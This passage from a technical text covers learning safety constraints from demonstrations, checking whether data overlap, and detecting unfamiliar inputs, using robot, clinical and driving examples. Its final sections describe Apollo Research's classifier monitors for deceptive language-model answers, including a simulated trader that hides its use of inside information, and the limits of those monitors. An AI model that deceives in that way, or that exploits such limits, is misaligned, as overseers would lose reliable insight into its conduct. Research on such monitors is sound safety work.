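After hours, the engineer sets up a foam dummy that slides into the robot's path one metre ahead, the closest that people in this corridor tend to step out. The robot brakes as in the earlier stopping-distance example. The engineer tests it at 1.2 metres per second, then raises the speed by 0.1 each run. At 1.4 the robot stops two centimetres short. At 1.5 it hits the dummy, and at 1.6 it hits it at about 0.75 metres per second. The engineer now has measurements to justify having the monitor forbid 1.6 wherever someone may step out at that distance.

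Two centimetres is too little to rely on, so the engineer considers a limit of 1.3. The engineer needs 59 runs at 1.3 without contact to show with 95% confidence that the robot hits the dummy in at most 5% of such encounters. The result would apply only to this floor and these brakes, so a wet floor would need its own trial. The runs also test only for collisions, because a dummy can't be startled. If frightening people counts as harm, the engineer still has to ask the people who use the corridor.

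## What an avoided state reveals about the constraint

A trial with a dummy shows what happens at 1.6 metres per second, but not why the operator never drove that fast. The reason matters when nobody can run a trial, because the first view forbids any undemonstrated state whatever the reason, while the second forbids it only if the operator gave up reward to avoid it.

The missing passes have at least four possible explanations. The speed may be forbidden. It may be allowed but pointless, because the goods lift keeps to a timetable. The motor may be unable to reach it. Or the speed may be harmless in itself but leave the robot unable to stop when somebody steps out. Any of the four could have produced the same 200 recordings.

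### A game between policies and a constraint

Kim and colleagues try to separate forbidden states from merely unrewarding ones by combining demonstrations of several tasks. In its simplest form, with one task, their method is a game between two algorithms, a policy player and a constraint player.

1. The policy player finds the policy π that earns the most reward under the current constraint.
2. The constraint player looks for the cost function c that best separates the learner's policies from the demonstrator's policy π_E. For each policy, it measures

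 J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)

 where J is the expected total cost, and it averages this gap over all the policies found so far.
3. The new cost function becomes the constraint, and the players repeat both steps.

If the true constraint is among the candidates, then after enough rounds one of the learned constraints yields a policy that gets at least as much reward as the demonstrator and is almost as safe. The demonstrator must be safe but need not be optimal. This guarantee covers only the demonstrated task, so the learned constraint may still be wrong about states that the task gives a policy no reason to enter.

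With one task, a problem arises when the learner gets a bonus for randomness, as is common practice, because it then gives every reachable state some probability. In the earlier example of three routes to an office, the learner takes the laboratory route on 73% of trips, the lobby on 26.8% and the basement on 0.2%, while the operator always takes the lobby. The constraint player gains by penalizing any route that the learner takes more often than the operator. It gains a lot from penalizing the laboratory and very little from penalizing the basement, but it loses nothing by forbidding both. If nothing else limits the constraint, the constraint player forbids every state the demonstrator didn't visit, and the second view becomes equivalent to the first.

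In a second task, the operator fetches files from an archive. The basement route earns 10, the lobby route 5 and the laboratory route 4, and the operator takes the basement route every time.

| Route | Office task: learner / operator | Archive task: learner / operator | Gain from forbidding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 73.0% / 0% | 0.2% / 0% | +73.2 points |
| Lobby | 26.8% / 100% | 0.7% / 0% | −72.5 points |
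| Basement | 0.2% / 0% | 99.1% / 100% | −0.7 points |

Forbidding the basement now makes the constraint player slightly worse off, so it permits the basement and still forbids the laboratory.

### Ten goals in one maze

Kim and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but every step inside one broke the constraint. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal in the rightmost column and two possible starts on the left. Agents trained with knowledge of the walls supplied the demonstrations, and the learner had to work out where the walls were.

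With data from one task, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training a separate network for each task and combining their outputs, by averaging them or taking the highest, also failed, possibly because some corridors are used by only one task. The other nine networks have no demonstrations in such a corridor, so they can all wrongly classify it as a wall and override the tenth network's output. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze, and its policies matched the experts' reward and safety after only one round.

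The extra tasks helped because they took the demonstrator through more of the open maze. The learner could still have mistaken a dead end for a wall if none of the ten tasks required entering it.

Knowing the form of the constraint can partly replace this coverage. In two other tests, the learner had only one task but knew that the constraint was a linear function of the robot's speed or position, and it recovered both limits almost exactly. When Kim and colleagues added noise to the demonstrator's actions, the learner no longer recovered the exact limit, but it still found a policy that was as safe as the demonstrator and got more reward.

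### How many tasks are enough

The learner would need far more tasks to recover an arbitrary constraint without knowing its form. With S states and A actions, the constraint is a list of S · A costs. Each demonstrated policy that reaches the limit supplies one equation, so Kim and colleagues require S · A optimal policies, none of which is a mixture of the others. For a robot with 1,000 states and eight speeds, that is 8,000 policies.

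Kim and colleagues also require each policy's occupancy to lie in the interior of the set of possible occupancies. In a finite problem, each policy must therefore visit every reachable state-action pair with positive probability. This is the positivity condition again, and a demonstrator who obeys a hard constraint can't satisfy it. They call their assumptions "quite strong" and regard full recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems.

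Their weaker guarantee assumes that tasks come at random from a fixed distribution and share the same dynamics and constraint. With enough tasks, the learner will probably be nearly as safe as the demonstrator, and earn nearly as much, on average over new tasks from that distribution. For tasks of a given length, the number needed grows in proportion to

log(N/δ) / ε²

where N is the number of candidate constraints, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and ε is the acceptable error. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Going from a thousand candidates to a million, with δ at 5%, takes only about 1.7 times as many.

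The guarantee covers new deliveries of the same kind as the old ones, made by the same robot in the same building. It doesn't cover kinds of jobs that the distribution never produces, and it provides little assurance about rare ones. If one task in 1,000 leads to the basement and the robot breaks the constraint every time it goes there, those violations occur on only 0.1% of tasks. The guarantee covers the robot that is running late only if the distribution included urgent deliveries, and even then only on average.

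### Constraints that still belong to the old task

Another way to find out whether a state was unrewarding is to see if a reward-seeking learner tries to go there. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, fit boxes around the demonstrated behaviour and start with rules that forbid everything outside them. They count how often a learner breaks each rule while training, then drop the rules it rarely breaks, because those rules cover places with little reward. In a small navigation example, the only remaining rule covers the region with the obstacle.

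The rules that remain still depend on the task. In simulation, a robot had to avoid hazards while either reaching a goal or pushing a box to one.

| Rules learned from | Used for | Reward | Cost from hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | Reaching a goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Pushing a box | Reaching a goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Pushing a box | Pushing a box | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Reaching a goal | Pushing a box | 0.6 | 54.5 |

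Constraints learned from the pushing task were so strict that the robot rarely reached its goals when they were applied to the goal task. When constraints from the goal task were applied to pushing, they were loose enough that the hazard cost doubled. Constraints transferred better between two kinds of robot doing the same task. So the learned constraints depended on what the demonstrator was trying to do, even when the hazards were the same.

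Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to remove the task's influence directly. They infer one overall reward from the demonstrations, attribute as much of it as possible to the task, and treat the rest as the constraint. They tested this on a simulated robot carrying objects on a tray, using 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. On new objects, their method succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials, while the success rates of several other methods fell sharply. Jang and colleagues suggest the other methods' constraints still contained parts of the old task.

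An engineer has to choose which features may count towards the task. If noise isn't one of them, those features won't account for an operator avoiding a loading bay because it's noisy, and the avoidance will still look like a safety rule.

### States from which failure is inevitable

Even when the demonstrations show that a region is off limits, the learner may not have found the harm itself. The delivery robot needs 0.72 metres to stop from 1.2 metres per second. If it is heading at that speed for a wall half a metre away and can't steer away, it hasn't hit the wall yet, but it will. It is already in the backward reachable tube, like the fast car close to a tree in the earlier forest example.

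Qadri and colleagues prove a lemma, illustrated by the forest example, that avoiding the failures and avoiding the whole tube lead to the same best policies. Their theorem describes what the game of Kim and colleagues recovers after one round, with unlimited data and an exact solver.

1. The learner starts with no constraint and a bonus for randomness, so it visits every state s with some positive frequency ρ_L(s).
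2. A classifier learns to tell the learner's states from the demonstrator's. Its best possible output is log[ ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s) ], where ρ_E(s) is the demonstrator's frequency.
3. Inside the tube, ρ_E is zero, so the output is infinite.
4. Outside the tube, ρ_E is positive, so the output is finite.

The states with infinite output are therefore exactly the tube.

The result depends on the fourth step. The output is infinite wherever the demonstrator never went, for whatever reason. If the demonstrations leave out a safe basement, the classifier marks the basement in the same way as a state one step from a crash. Qadri and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the demonstrator also randomises over everything permitted, which they say is difficult to guarantee in practice. With several tasks, the demonstrations only have to cover the safe states between them. Either way, the proof needs positivity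 over the entire safe region, because an unvisited state then has only one possible explanation. (A state that the learner can't reach either gives a ratio of zero to zero, so the formula has no answer for it.)

To test the theorem, Qadri and colleagues simulated a vehicle steering around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. They gave one version strong control over speed and turning, and another less than half as much. For each version, they collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They also computed the true tube numerically from the known obstacle and dynamics.

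Each learned constraint resembled the true tube for its vehicle, and both the tube and the constraint were larger for the less agile vehicle. For the agile vehicle, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle, which may explain why earlier experiments with agile robots seemed to recover the failures themselves. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to thin coverage in parts of the state space. They stopped at about 200 tasks because each task required training a separate policy.

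### Moving the constraint to another vehicle

Because the tube depends on the dynamics, a learned constraint may not suit a different machine. A second delivery robot that brakes twice as hard would need only 0.36 metres to stop from 1.2 metres per second. Under the first robot's constraint, it would have to start slowing down 0.72 metres from a wall, which is safe but twice the distance it needs.

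In the other direction, the slow-braking robot inherits a constraint that lets it drive at 1.2 metres per second until it is 0.36 metres from a wall. If the robot plans its whole path under this constraint, it will brake early enough, because braking later would take it into a forbidden state. But a safety monitor that checks only the present state would allow the robot to drive at 1.2 metres per second half a metre from the wall, where it can no longer stop in time.

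Qadri and colleagues expect a plan to be overcautious when a constraint from a moderately agile vehicle is applied to a less agile one. That doesn't seem to follow from their assumptions. They assume the less agile vehicle's tube contains the more agile vehicle's tube, so any plan that keeps the less agile vehicle out of its own tube also satisfies the inherited constraint. The inherited constraint therefore doesn't force the plan to be any more cautious than it already has to be.

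One proposal for recovering the failure states themselves is to collect demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and keep only the states that every learned constraint forbids. This would remove states that are dangerous only for machines with poor brakes, but it would still keep any state that every operator avoids out of habit.

### Clinicians and drivers

The reason for avoiding a state is usually unknown in records of real people, unlike in simulated experiments, where the researcher chooses the constraint and usually also trains the demonstrator. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) describes constraints learned from the intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. One of the treatments was a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Typical doses are 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms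 per kilogram per minute, and doses above 0.75 are associated with higher mortality.

Physicians exceeded a dose of 0.75 in 2.27% of the recorded decisions, compared with 7.44% for a policy trained without constraints. High doses are therefore rare in the records, and physicians may have reserved them for patients who needed them. Patients in the same recorded state also received different doses. Fang and colleagues attribute this to physicians considering each patient's history, so their model uses the history as well.

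No treatment in the records is labeled as a violation, so Fang and colleagues trained a model on the records, used it to generate treatments with unusually high reward, and took those as the unsafe examples. The policy learned under the resulting constraint never gave a dose above 0.11. They don't consider this overly conservative, since a policy based on their handwritten cost function never gave the drug at all. But 0.11 is near the bottom of the typical range, and the physicians went above 0.75 in about one decision in 44. If even some of those doses were right, the policy is too strict for the sickest patients.

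The learned cost rises with mortality, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of decisions. It also rises with organ failure and blood lactate, which measure how ill a patient is. Very ill patients die more often under any treatment, so part of the cost may reflect the severity of their illness rather than their physicians' decisions.

The test of the policies also shows only a small benefit from the constraint. It used equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, and selected the half whose actual doses were closest to the policy's. Choosing at random would give 50% survivors. For the best algorithm, the figure was 60.0% with the learned constraint and 58.9% without any constraint, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

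Road traffic offers far more demonstrations, but nobody knows which rules the drivers kept. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a driving test from recordings of German motorways. They didn't use the human drivers as demonstrators because they would have had no true constraint to check the results against. They trained artificial drivers to keep two limits, a top speed of 40 metres per second (144 kilometres per hour) and a distance of at least 20 metres to other cars. Baert and colleagues, who tried their maximum-entropy method on this benchmark, point out that these limits are arbitrary and that even an agent trained on the true limits couldn't avoid all violations. A good score therefore shows that a method can recover an artificial rule in realistic traffic, but not that it can recover the rules human drivers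 follow.

Human drivers also differ. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe a method that sorts the recordings into groups of similar drivers and learns a separate constraint for each group. This keeps a cautious driver's habits from becoming a rule for everyone, but it doesn't show why the driver has them. Lorries in the European Union, for example, have limiters that hold them to about 90 kilometres per hour, so recordings would show a very consistent top speed whatever the drivers think is safe.

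### A comparison with human demonstrations

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses human demonstrators and known constraints. People used a keyboard to steer simulated robots through four tasks, and each method learned from 40 of their runs per task. The paper's method, SafeQIL, described earlier, limits the estimated value of unfamiliar states, regardless of why people avoided them. The table compares it with a learner that ignores safety and with a method from Liu, Luo and colleagues that estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints. Each cell lists the average safety cost, then the reward.

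| Task | People | No constraint | SafeQIL | Distribution over constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0 / 11.4 | 49.2 / 27.5 | 34.2 / 5.3 | 63.0 / 21.9 |
| Drive in a circle | 0 / 24.3 | 392.2 / 58.8 | 29.3 / 27.1 | 5.5 / 26.3 |
| Press buttons | 0 / 14.1 | 299.3 / 19.5 | 70.1 / −3.8 | 34.7 / −14.1 |
| Push an object | 0 / 7.5 | 245.4 / 1.5 | 57.2 / −0.6 | 55.8 / −9.1 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost in every task, by 30% to 92%, but no method matched the human demonstrators, who had no violations. The method that infers constraints came close in the circle task, where the only constraint is a boundary and crossing it earns a lot of reward. In the goal task, which has scattered hazards, it was no safer than learning without a constraint.

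The pushing task shows a further difficulty for the second view. The people earned more reward there than the learner that ignored safety, so comparing the two can't show how much reward the people gave up to stay safe. Inferring a constraint from the reward a demonstrator gave up requires a learner skilled enough to find the better option that the demonstrator turned down.

### Changing one thing at a time

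An engineer can learn more about why the operator avoided 1.6 metres per second by changing the conditions and recording again, because more recordings under the same conditions won't show the reason.

| Possible reason | What to change | What the operator should then do |
|---|---|---|
| It earned nothing | Give the operator urgent deliveries | Drive faster |
| The motor couldn't reach it | Also fit a faster motor | Drive faster |
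| The robot couldn't stop in time | Also fit better brakes | Drive faster, as far as the brakes allow |
| Speed itself is forbidden | All of the above | Stay at or below 1.2 |

The changes have to accumulate in this order because we learn nothing from a faster motor unless the operator has a reason to use it, or from better brakes unless the motor can go faster.

An operator who stays at 1.2 so as to stop within 0.72 metres could drive at about 1.7 with brakes twice as strong. If the operator drives at up to 1.7 once the stronger brakes are fitted, the old limit came from the stopping distance, and the engineer should write the rule in terms of distance. If the operator stays at 1.2, stopping distance was probably not the reason.

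Habit would produce the same result as a ban on going faster, since people who have driven at 1.2 for years may not notice that they could speed up. Recording a new operator who has only used the improved robot would help to separate the two explanations, as long as nobody trained that operator to copy the old speed. Finding reasons that the recordings don't capture requires new measurements. If the operator slows down only outside rooms with sleeping patients, no change to the robot will reveal this, but adding room numbers and times to the recordings might.

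## Whether the edge of the demonstrated region can be found

Adding room numbers and times to the recordings makes it easier to learn why the operator slowed down, but harder to tell which situations the recordings cover, because with enough detail every new situation differs from the recorded ones in some way. A learner has to detect where the data end before it can forbid what lies beyond them, abstain there, or widen its bounds with distance from them. Statisticians have several ways to check where the characteristics of treated and untreated patients stop overlapping, and machine-learning researchers train detectors to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

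### What a propensity histogram can hide

The usual check in causal inference starts with a model that predicts each patient's treatment from the recorded characteristics. The analyst plots the resulting propensity scores separately for treated and untreated patients, then looks for scores where only one group appears.

This would work well with the true scores, because a group that never receives the treatment has a score of exactly zero. But the analyst has to estimate the scores. In the earlier drug example, none of the 15 people in the last group took the new drug. A simple logistic model, with one coefficient for V and one for W, still gives them a score of about 6%, because in that model V changes the odds by the same factor whatever W is. The histogram would show 15 untreated people at 6% and no treated people at that score. In a larger study, other people with a score of 6% might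 have taken the drug, and the histogram would no longer show the gap.

For a treatment like speed, the analyst needs a model of how likely each speed is in each situation. Ring and Schomaker object that this approach requires data on every treatment level for everybody, even when the research question involves only some levels. Their diagnostic instead counts how much recorded data lies near each case the question covers. The analyst must decide what counts as near and how much data is enough. For a pass at 1.25 metres per second, the delivery robot's recordings contain at least five passes within 0.15 metres per second of that speed, but none closer than 0.05.

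### Counting the records that matter

When an analyst weights records by inverse probability, a few of them can dominate the result. The *effective sample size* expresses this as a number of equally weighted records:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The ESS equals the number of records when all the weights are equal. If nine records have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 11, the ESS is 20²/130, or about 3.

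*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an extreme case from the evaluation of a learned policy for treating stroke patients. The data covered 44,894 patients, but the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of them, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. The largest weight was about 980 trillion. Capping the weights at 10 reduced their variance, but the resulting estimate differed from a model-based one by almost three times the study's tolerance.

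A high effective sample size doesn't show that every group has data. In the drug example, suppose we want the relapse rate if everyone took the new drug. The 101 people who took it have weights of 1.34, 2.46 or 4, depending on their group, which gives a high effective sample size of 82. The formula only includes people who took the drug, so the 15 people with no counterpart don't affect it. They can be detected from the sum of the weights, which is 231, 15 less than the population of 246.

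### How few patients support a sepsis policy

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published a policy for treating sepsis, learned from intensive-care records. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), they estimated its value by weighting patients by how likely their actual treatment would have been under the policy. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) point out that such methods in effect keep only the patients whose physicians happened to do what the policy recommends. They tested four modern versions on sepsis data and judged all of them unreliable for this problem.

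As with the delivery robot's long journeys, fewer records match with every further decision. Suppose there are 17,000 patients, the policy always recommends a single treatment, and physicians independently choose it with the same probability each time. This is how many patients would match the policy throughout:

| Agreement per decision | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 15 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
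| 80% | 5,571 | 1,825 | 598 |
| 60% | 1,322 | 103 | 8 |
| 40% | 174 | 2 | 0.02 |

Patients with short stays are much more likely to match, because their physicians made fewer decisions. If half the patients had 5 decisions and half had 15, with 60% agreement on each decision, about 660 short-stay patients and only four long-stay patients would match. Correct weights would restore the balance between the two groups, but the estimate for long-stay patients would depend on those four people.

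Better estimators only partly solve this. Komorowski and colleagues divided by the sum of the weights, which reduces the variance but adds some bias. If only one patient matches, this estimate is that patient's outcome. Doubly robust methods add a fitted model of the outcomes, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* notes that their performance still depends on the effective sample size.

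Another option is to let the policy choose only from treatments that physicians have already used in the same state. Every step is then familiar, but the whole sequence may still be one that no patient received. Checking each step separately will miss this problem, but an effective sample size calculated over whole sequences will reveal it.

### Describing who is missing

An analyst who finds a gap needs to know which people are in it. *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart, 2021) automates the search for them.

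1. They sort the propensity scores into 100 bins and pick out the bins that contain people from only one treatment group.
2. They test whether each of these bins is surprisingly lopsided, given the sizes of the two groups, and correct for having tested many bins.
3. They train a decision tree to tell people in the flagged bins from everyone else, and drop branches that cover very few of them.
4. They turn the remaining branches into sentences about the characteristics.

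This was tested on a software company's email campaign, after one segment was deleted from the customers who had received the emails. Customers in that segment had profiles between 1,500 and 1,800 days old and had received their last email less than 50 days before. The method recovered these rules. The result is useful, but the gap was simple and had sharp edges, which suits a decision tree.

Wolf and colleagues want to detect structural gaps, not groups that are missing by chance, but I don't think their test can distinguish the two. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people were treated, and one bin contains 40 people with scores of about 2.5%, none of them treated. The test would flag this bin because, if the treated and untreated groups had the same distribution of scores, we would expect some of the 300 treated people to be in it. But if the true score is 2.5%, there is a 36% chance that none of the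 40 would be treated, so positivity may well hold.

Decision trees also describe some gaps poorly. The delivery robot's operator may have driven fast only when people were far away. The missing cases then lie beyond a diagonal line on a plot of speed against distance, and a tree that splits on one quantity at a time can only approximate that line with a staircase. Ring and Schomaker mention two other tree methods, but these so far handle only yes-or-no treatments, and the analyst has to set the thresholds that define a gap.

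### A test that starts by assuming the worst

*Testing Limited Overlap* (Ma, Sasaki and Wang, 2024) provides a formal test of whether overlap is too poor, which an analyst can't tell from a histogram. Its null hypothesis is that the average of 1/e across the population is infinite, where e is the propensity score. If that is true, the usual error bars for inverse-probability weighting are unreliable.

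Whether the average of 1/e is infinite depends on how quickly scores become rarer near zero. With evenly spread scores, as in the earlier trimming example, it is infinite. If the density of scores is 2e, which falls to zero at e = 0, the average is 2. The test takes the k smallest estimated scores, inverts them, and rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. It then checks whether their spacing fits a finite average much better than an infinite one.

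Rejecting the hypothesis is evidence that overlap is good enough. Failing to reject it could mean that overlap is poor or that the data are insufficient to tell. In one set of simulations, overlap was good enough and each sample had 8,000 people. The test rejected the hypothesis only 15% of the time when it used the 25 smallest scores, and 51% of the time when it used the 100 smallest.

Ma, Sasaki and Wang applied the test to a version of the job-training data with 185 trainees and a comparison group of 2,490 people. For small propensity scores, the test never came close to rejecting poor overlap. On the heart catheter data, it rejected poor overlap in every analysis that used at least 75 of the most extreme scores, so Ma and colleagues expect standard estimators to be reliable there. But Susmann and colleagues tried a standard estimator on the same data and got a useless interval. The difference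 may come from how each study modelled the propensity scores. The test requires accurate estimates of the smallest scores, which are the hardest to estimate.

### New cases outside the recorded ones

All these checks compare people who are already in the data. If the delivery robot drives into a basement that the operator never visited, there are no records from the basement to plot on a histogram.

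*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) measures how far a new case is from all the recorded ones. In its example, a model that predicts one more year of education raises yearly income by $1,000 also predicts that 50 more years would raise it by $50,000. The software calculates either answer without a warning. The error bars usually widen farther from the recorded cases, but they are correct only if the model still holds there.

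King and Zeng prove a limit on how much two reasonable models can disagree. Suppose two models give about the same prediction at the centre of the data, and that their predictions change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance. At a distance d from the centre, they can differ by up to

(L₁ + L₂) · d

For example, two models might agree on the risk of passing someone at 1.2 metres per second, with each model's risk estimate changing by at most 0.1 per metre per second. Their estimates can then differ by up to 2 percentage points at 1.3 metres per second and by up to 8 at 1.6. Fitting the recorded passes more closely won't show which model is right at 1.6.

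To measure distance when there are many quantities, King and Zeng divide the difference in each quantity by its range in the data and then average the results. They also use a yes-or-no criterion, which is whether the new case x lies in the convex hull of the recorded cases x₁ to xₙ. It does if there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative, such that

Σ wᵢ = 1 and Σ wᵢ xᵢ = x

A linear-programming solver can search for such weights without having to construct the hull, which would be impractical with many quantities.

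The hull check can miss gaps inside the data. If the operator always drives around the loading bay, the recorded positions surround it, so the bay lies in their hull. Lindner and colleagues could treat everything in the hull of their points as safe because each point was an average over a whole run and they assumed linear costs. That argument doesn't apply to single positions, since there may be a pillar halfway between two safe ones.

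With many measurements, the check has the opposite fault and rejects nearly everything. If there are 200 recordings and a new case comes from the same source, the chance that any one continuous measurement falls within its recorded range is 199/201, or about 99%. The chance that every measurement does is 37% with 100 independent measurements and about 1 in 22,000 with 1,000. The hull is smaller than the box formed by these ranges, so the chance of falling inside it is even lower.

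A case outside the hull may still have a reliable answer if the analyst knows the right formula. The robot's stopping distance at 1.6 metres per second follows from the physics of braking, whatever speeds the recordings contain. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng argue that researchers usually aren't certain of the formula, and that checking against the data is then much better than assuming one. I think they are right about most hazards a safety monitor has to handle, other than braking.

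### Why more measurements make overlap harder

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that positivity becomes a very demanding assumption as the number of recorded characteristics grows. The result concerns strict positivity, which requires every propensity score to lie between η and 1 − η. Suppose half the population has the treatment and η is 0.1, so that every score lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

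1. Every score is between 0.1 and 0.9, so no combination of characteristics can be more than nine times as common in one group as in the other.
2. This limits how far apart the averages of any single quantity can be. For any quantity, including any weighted sum of the characteristics, the two groups' averages differ by at most √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) standard deviations, or about 2.67.
3. If the p characteristics are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, the squared differences in all p averages therefore add up to at most 2.67².
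4. Spreading this fixed total over p characteristics leaves less for each one. The average difference is at most

 √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p

The table gives this limit in standard deviations.

| Number of characteristics | Scores between 0.1 and 0.9 | Scores between 0.01 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.084 | 0.31 |

With 10 characteristics, the treated and untreated groups can differ a lot while every propensity score stays between 0.1 and 0.9. With 1,000, the groups must be nearly identical on average, almost as if treatment had been assigned at random. If they differ by even 0.1 standard deviations on each of 1,000 uncorrelated characteristics, some scores must fall outside that range. Collecting data on more patients doesn't help, because the limit applies to the whole population.

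Under the same condition, no classifier can predict the treatment correctly more than 90% of the time. This is a problem for data from a skilled operator, whose choices are usually predictable from a detailed description of the situation. Trimming may not leave much data. If the best possible classifier is right 99% of the time, at most 10% of the population can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

D'Amour and colleagues describe several ways around the problem. If the characteristics are strongly correlated, 1,000 of them may contain little more information than a few, as with neighbouring pixels in a camera image, which are usually similar. The limit is then looser. If the treatment depends on only a few characteristics, overlap in those few is enough. *A First Course in Causal Inference* adds that modelling the outcome becomes more important, because if the outcome depends only on a simple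 summary of the characteristics, the analyst needs to adjust only for that summary. In the corridor, the summary might be the distance left after braking. But the engineer has to know that nothing else affects the outcome, and the recordings alone may not show this.

### When extra words create a false gap

Overlap can also look worse than it is. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, studied this with hospital notes, which mix useful details about patients with many irrelevant words. In a simulation where positivity held, the treatment depended on one hidden characteristic, and the model's only inputs were many noisy signs of it. As Zhang and Cai added more signs, the model estimated extreme propensity scores for more people, although the true scores had not changed.

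As a remedy, they train a model that selects a small number of words. The model must still predict the treatment and the outcome, and it is penalized if its errors in the two predictions are related. Related errors suggest that the selected words leave out something that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

The method was tested on real intensive-care records, using both notes and structured data. Without word selection, the effective sample size was 21.6% of the records, and 24% of the propensity scores were extreme enough to need capping. With word selection, the effective sample size was 82.7% of the records, and 0% of the scores needed capping.

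Since nobody knows the true treatment effect in those records, the improvement could come from removing irrelevant words or from removing words that mattered. Unrelated errors don't prove that the selection kept everything important. In tests where the relevant information was spread over the whole document, selecting words made the estimates more biased than using the full text. Similarly, a robot that ignores most of its camera image will find more situations familiar, which helps if it ignores posters on the wall but not if it ignores a wet-floor sign.

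### Models that preferred foreign images

Engineers usually train a neural network to score how familiar an image is. An obvious choice is a model that estimates the probability density of the training images, so that a low density means an unfamiliar image.

In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that this could fail badly. They trained such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then showed it photographs of house numbers. The model gave the house numbers a higher density than the photographs it had learned from. It needed about 2.4 bits to encode each colour value in the house numbers, compared with about 3.5 for new photographs of animals and vehicles. (Fewer bits mean a higher density.)

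An input can have a high density without being typical. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent values, each from a bell curve centred on zero. The image with the highest density is all zeros, and its density is about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of an ordinary sample. But a sample almost never looks like that, because there are far more ways for the values to differ from zero. Smooth, low-contrast pictures such as house numbers can get a high density for the same reason. Later methods corrected many of these failures by comparing the density with that from a second model, which had learned only what image backgrounds tend to look like.

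### When no amount of familiar data is enough

If unfamiliar inputs may come from anywhere, including places where familiar inputs also occur, a detector that learns only from familiar inputs can't approach the best possible accuracy as its training data grow. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved this in 2022.

Suppose a detector must accept familiar images from a robot's camera and reject unfamiliar ones. 10% of familiar images show a trolley, and half the images the detector will judge are unfamiliar. In one building, no unfamiliar image shows a trolley, so the detector should accept every trolley image. In another building, every unfamiliar image shows a trolley, so about 91% of trolley images are unfamiliar and the detector should reject them. The training images are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show which rule to use.

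Fang and colleagues also proved that learning is possible under stronger conditions. In one case, the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, and the candidate detectors include nearly every way of dividing the inputs. So before relying on a detector, an engineer has to know something about the unfamiliar inputs, such as which kinds of hazard the building might contain.

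### Detectors that learn from successful runs

Robot developers often have many recordings of successful runs and few of failures. In 2025, Chen Xu and colleagues published FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successes. At each moment, it condenses the robot's observations and planned actions into a single score, and it raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit that varies during the task. Among the scores they compared, learned ones worked most consistently, especially one based on a density model.

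Successful runs are enough to set the rate of false alarms. To have alarms in about 5% of successful runs, an engineer can set the limit so that 5% of a separate set of successful recordings exceed it. This only works while new runs resemble those recordings. The engineer should count whole runs rather than single moments, because a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 100 steps would stop 63% of successful runs if the alarms were independent.

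The engineer can't use successful runs to learn what share of failures the detector misses, because that depends on whether failures score differently from successes. In the earlier experiments by Castañeda and colleagues, a filter that blocked actions when several learned models disagreed did little to reduce collisions. Disagreement was evidently a poor sign of danger there, and only a test that included collisions could show this.

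False alarms also become a problem when danger is rare. Suppose one pass in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of dangerous passes but raises an alarm on 5% of harmless ones. In 100,000 passes, it catches 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raises 4,995 false alarms. Only about 2% of its alarms are correct, so staff may start to ignore them.

### Monitors for language models

Developers of language models face the same question when they train a monitor on simple examples and then use it on long, varied tasks. In early 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, using short examples of honest and dishonest answers. They then tested these monitors in different situations, such as one in which a simulated trader hides its use of inside information.

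The monitors caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses when their threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses. This shows that a monitor can work well outside its training examples, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not consider the monitors reliable enough to be a robust defence. The monitors were also trained on examples of dishonesty, which a learner with only safe demonstrations would lack. At a 1% false alarm rate, an agent that writes 200 responses during a task would set off two false alarms on average, and possibly more if its work looks unlike the ordinary chat used to measure that rate.

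### A new poster and a new speed

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can mistakenly flag a harmless new state or accept a dangerous one that looks familiar. Adjusting its threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and some errors depend more on what the detector measures than on where the threshold is set.

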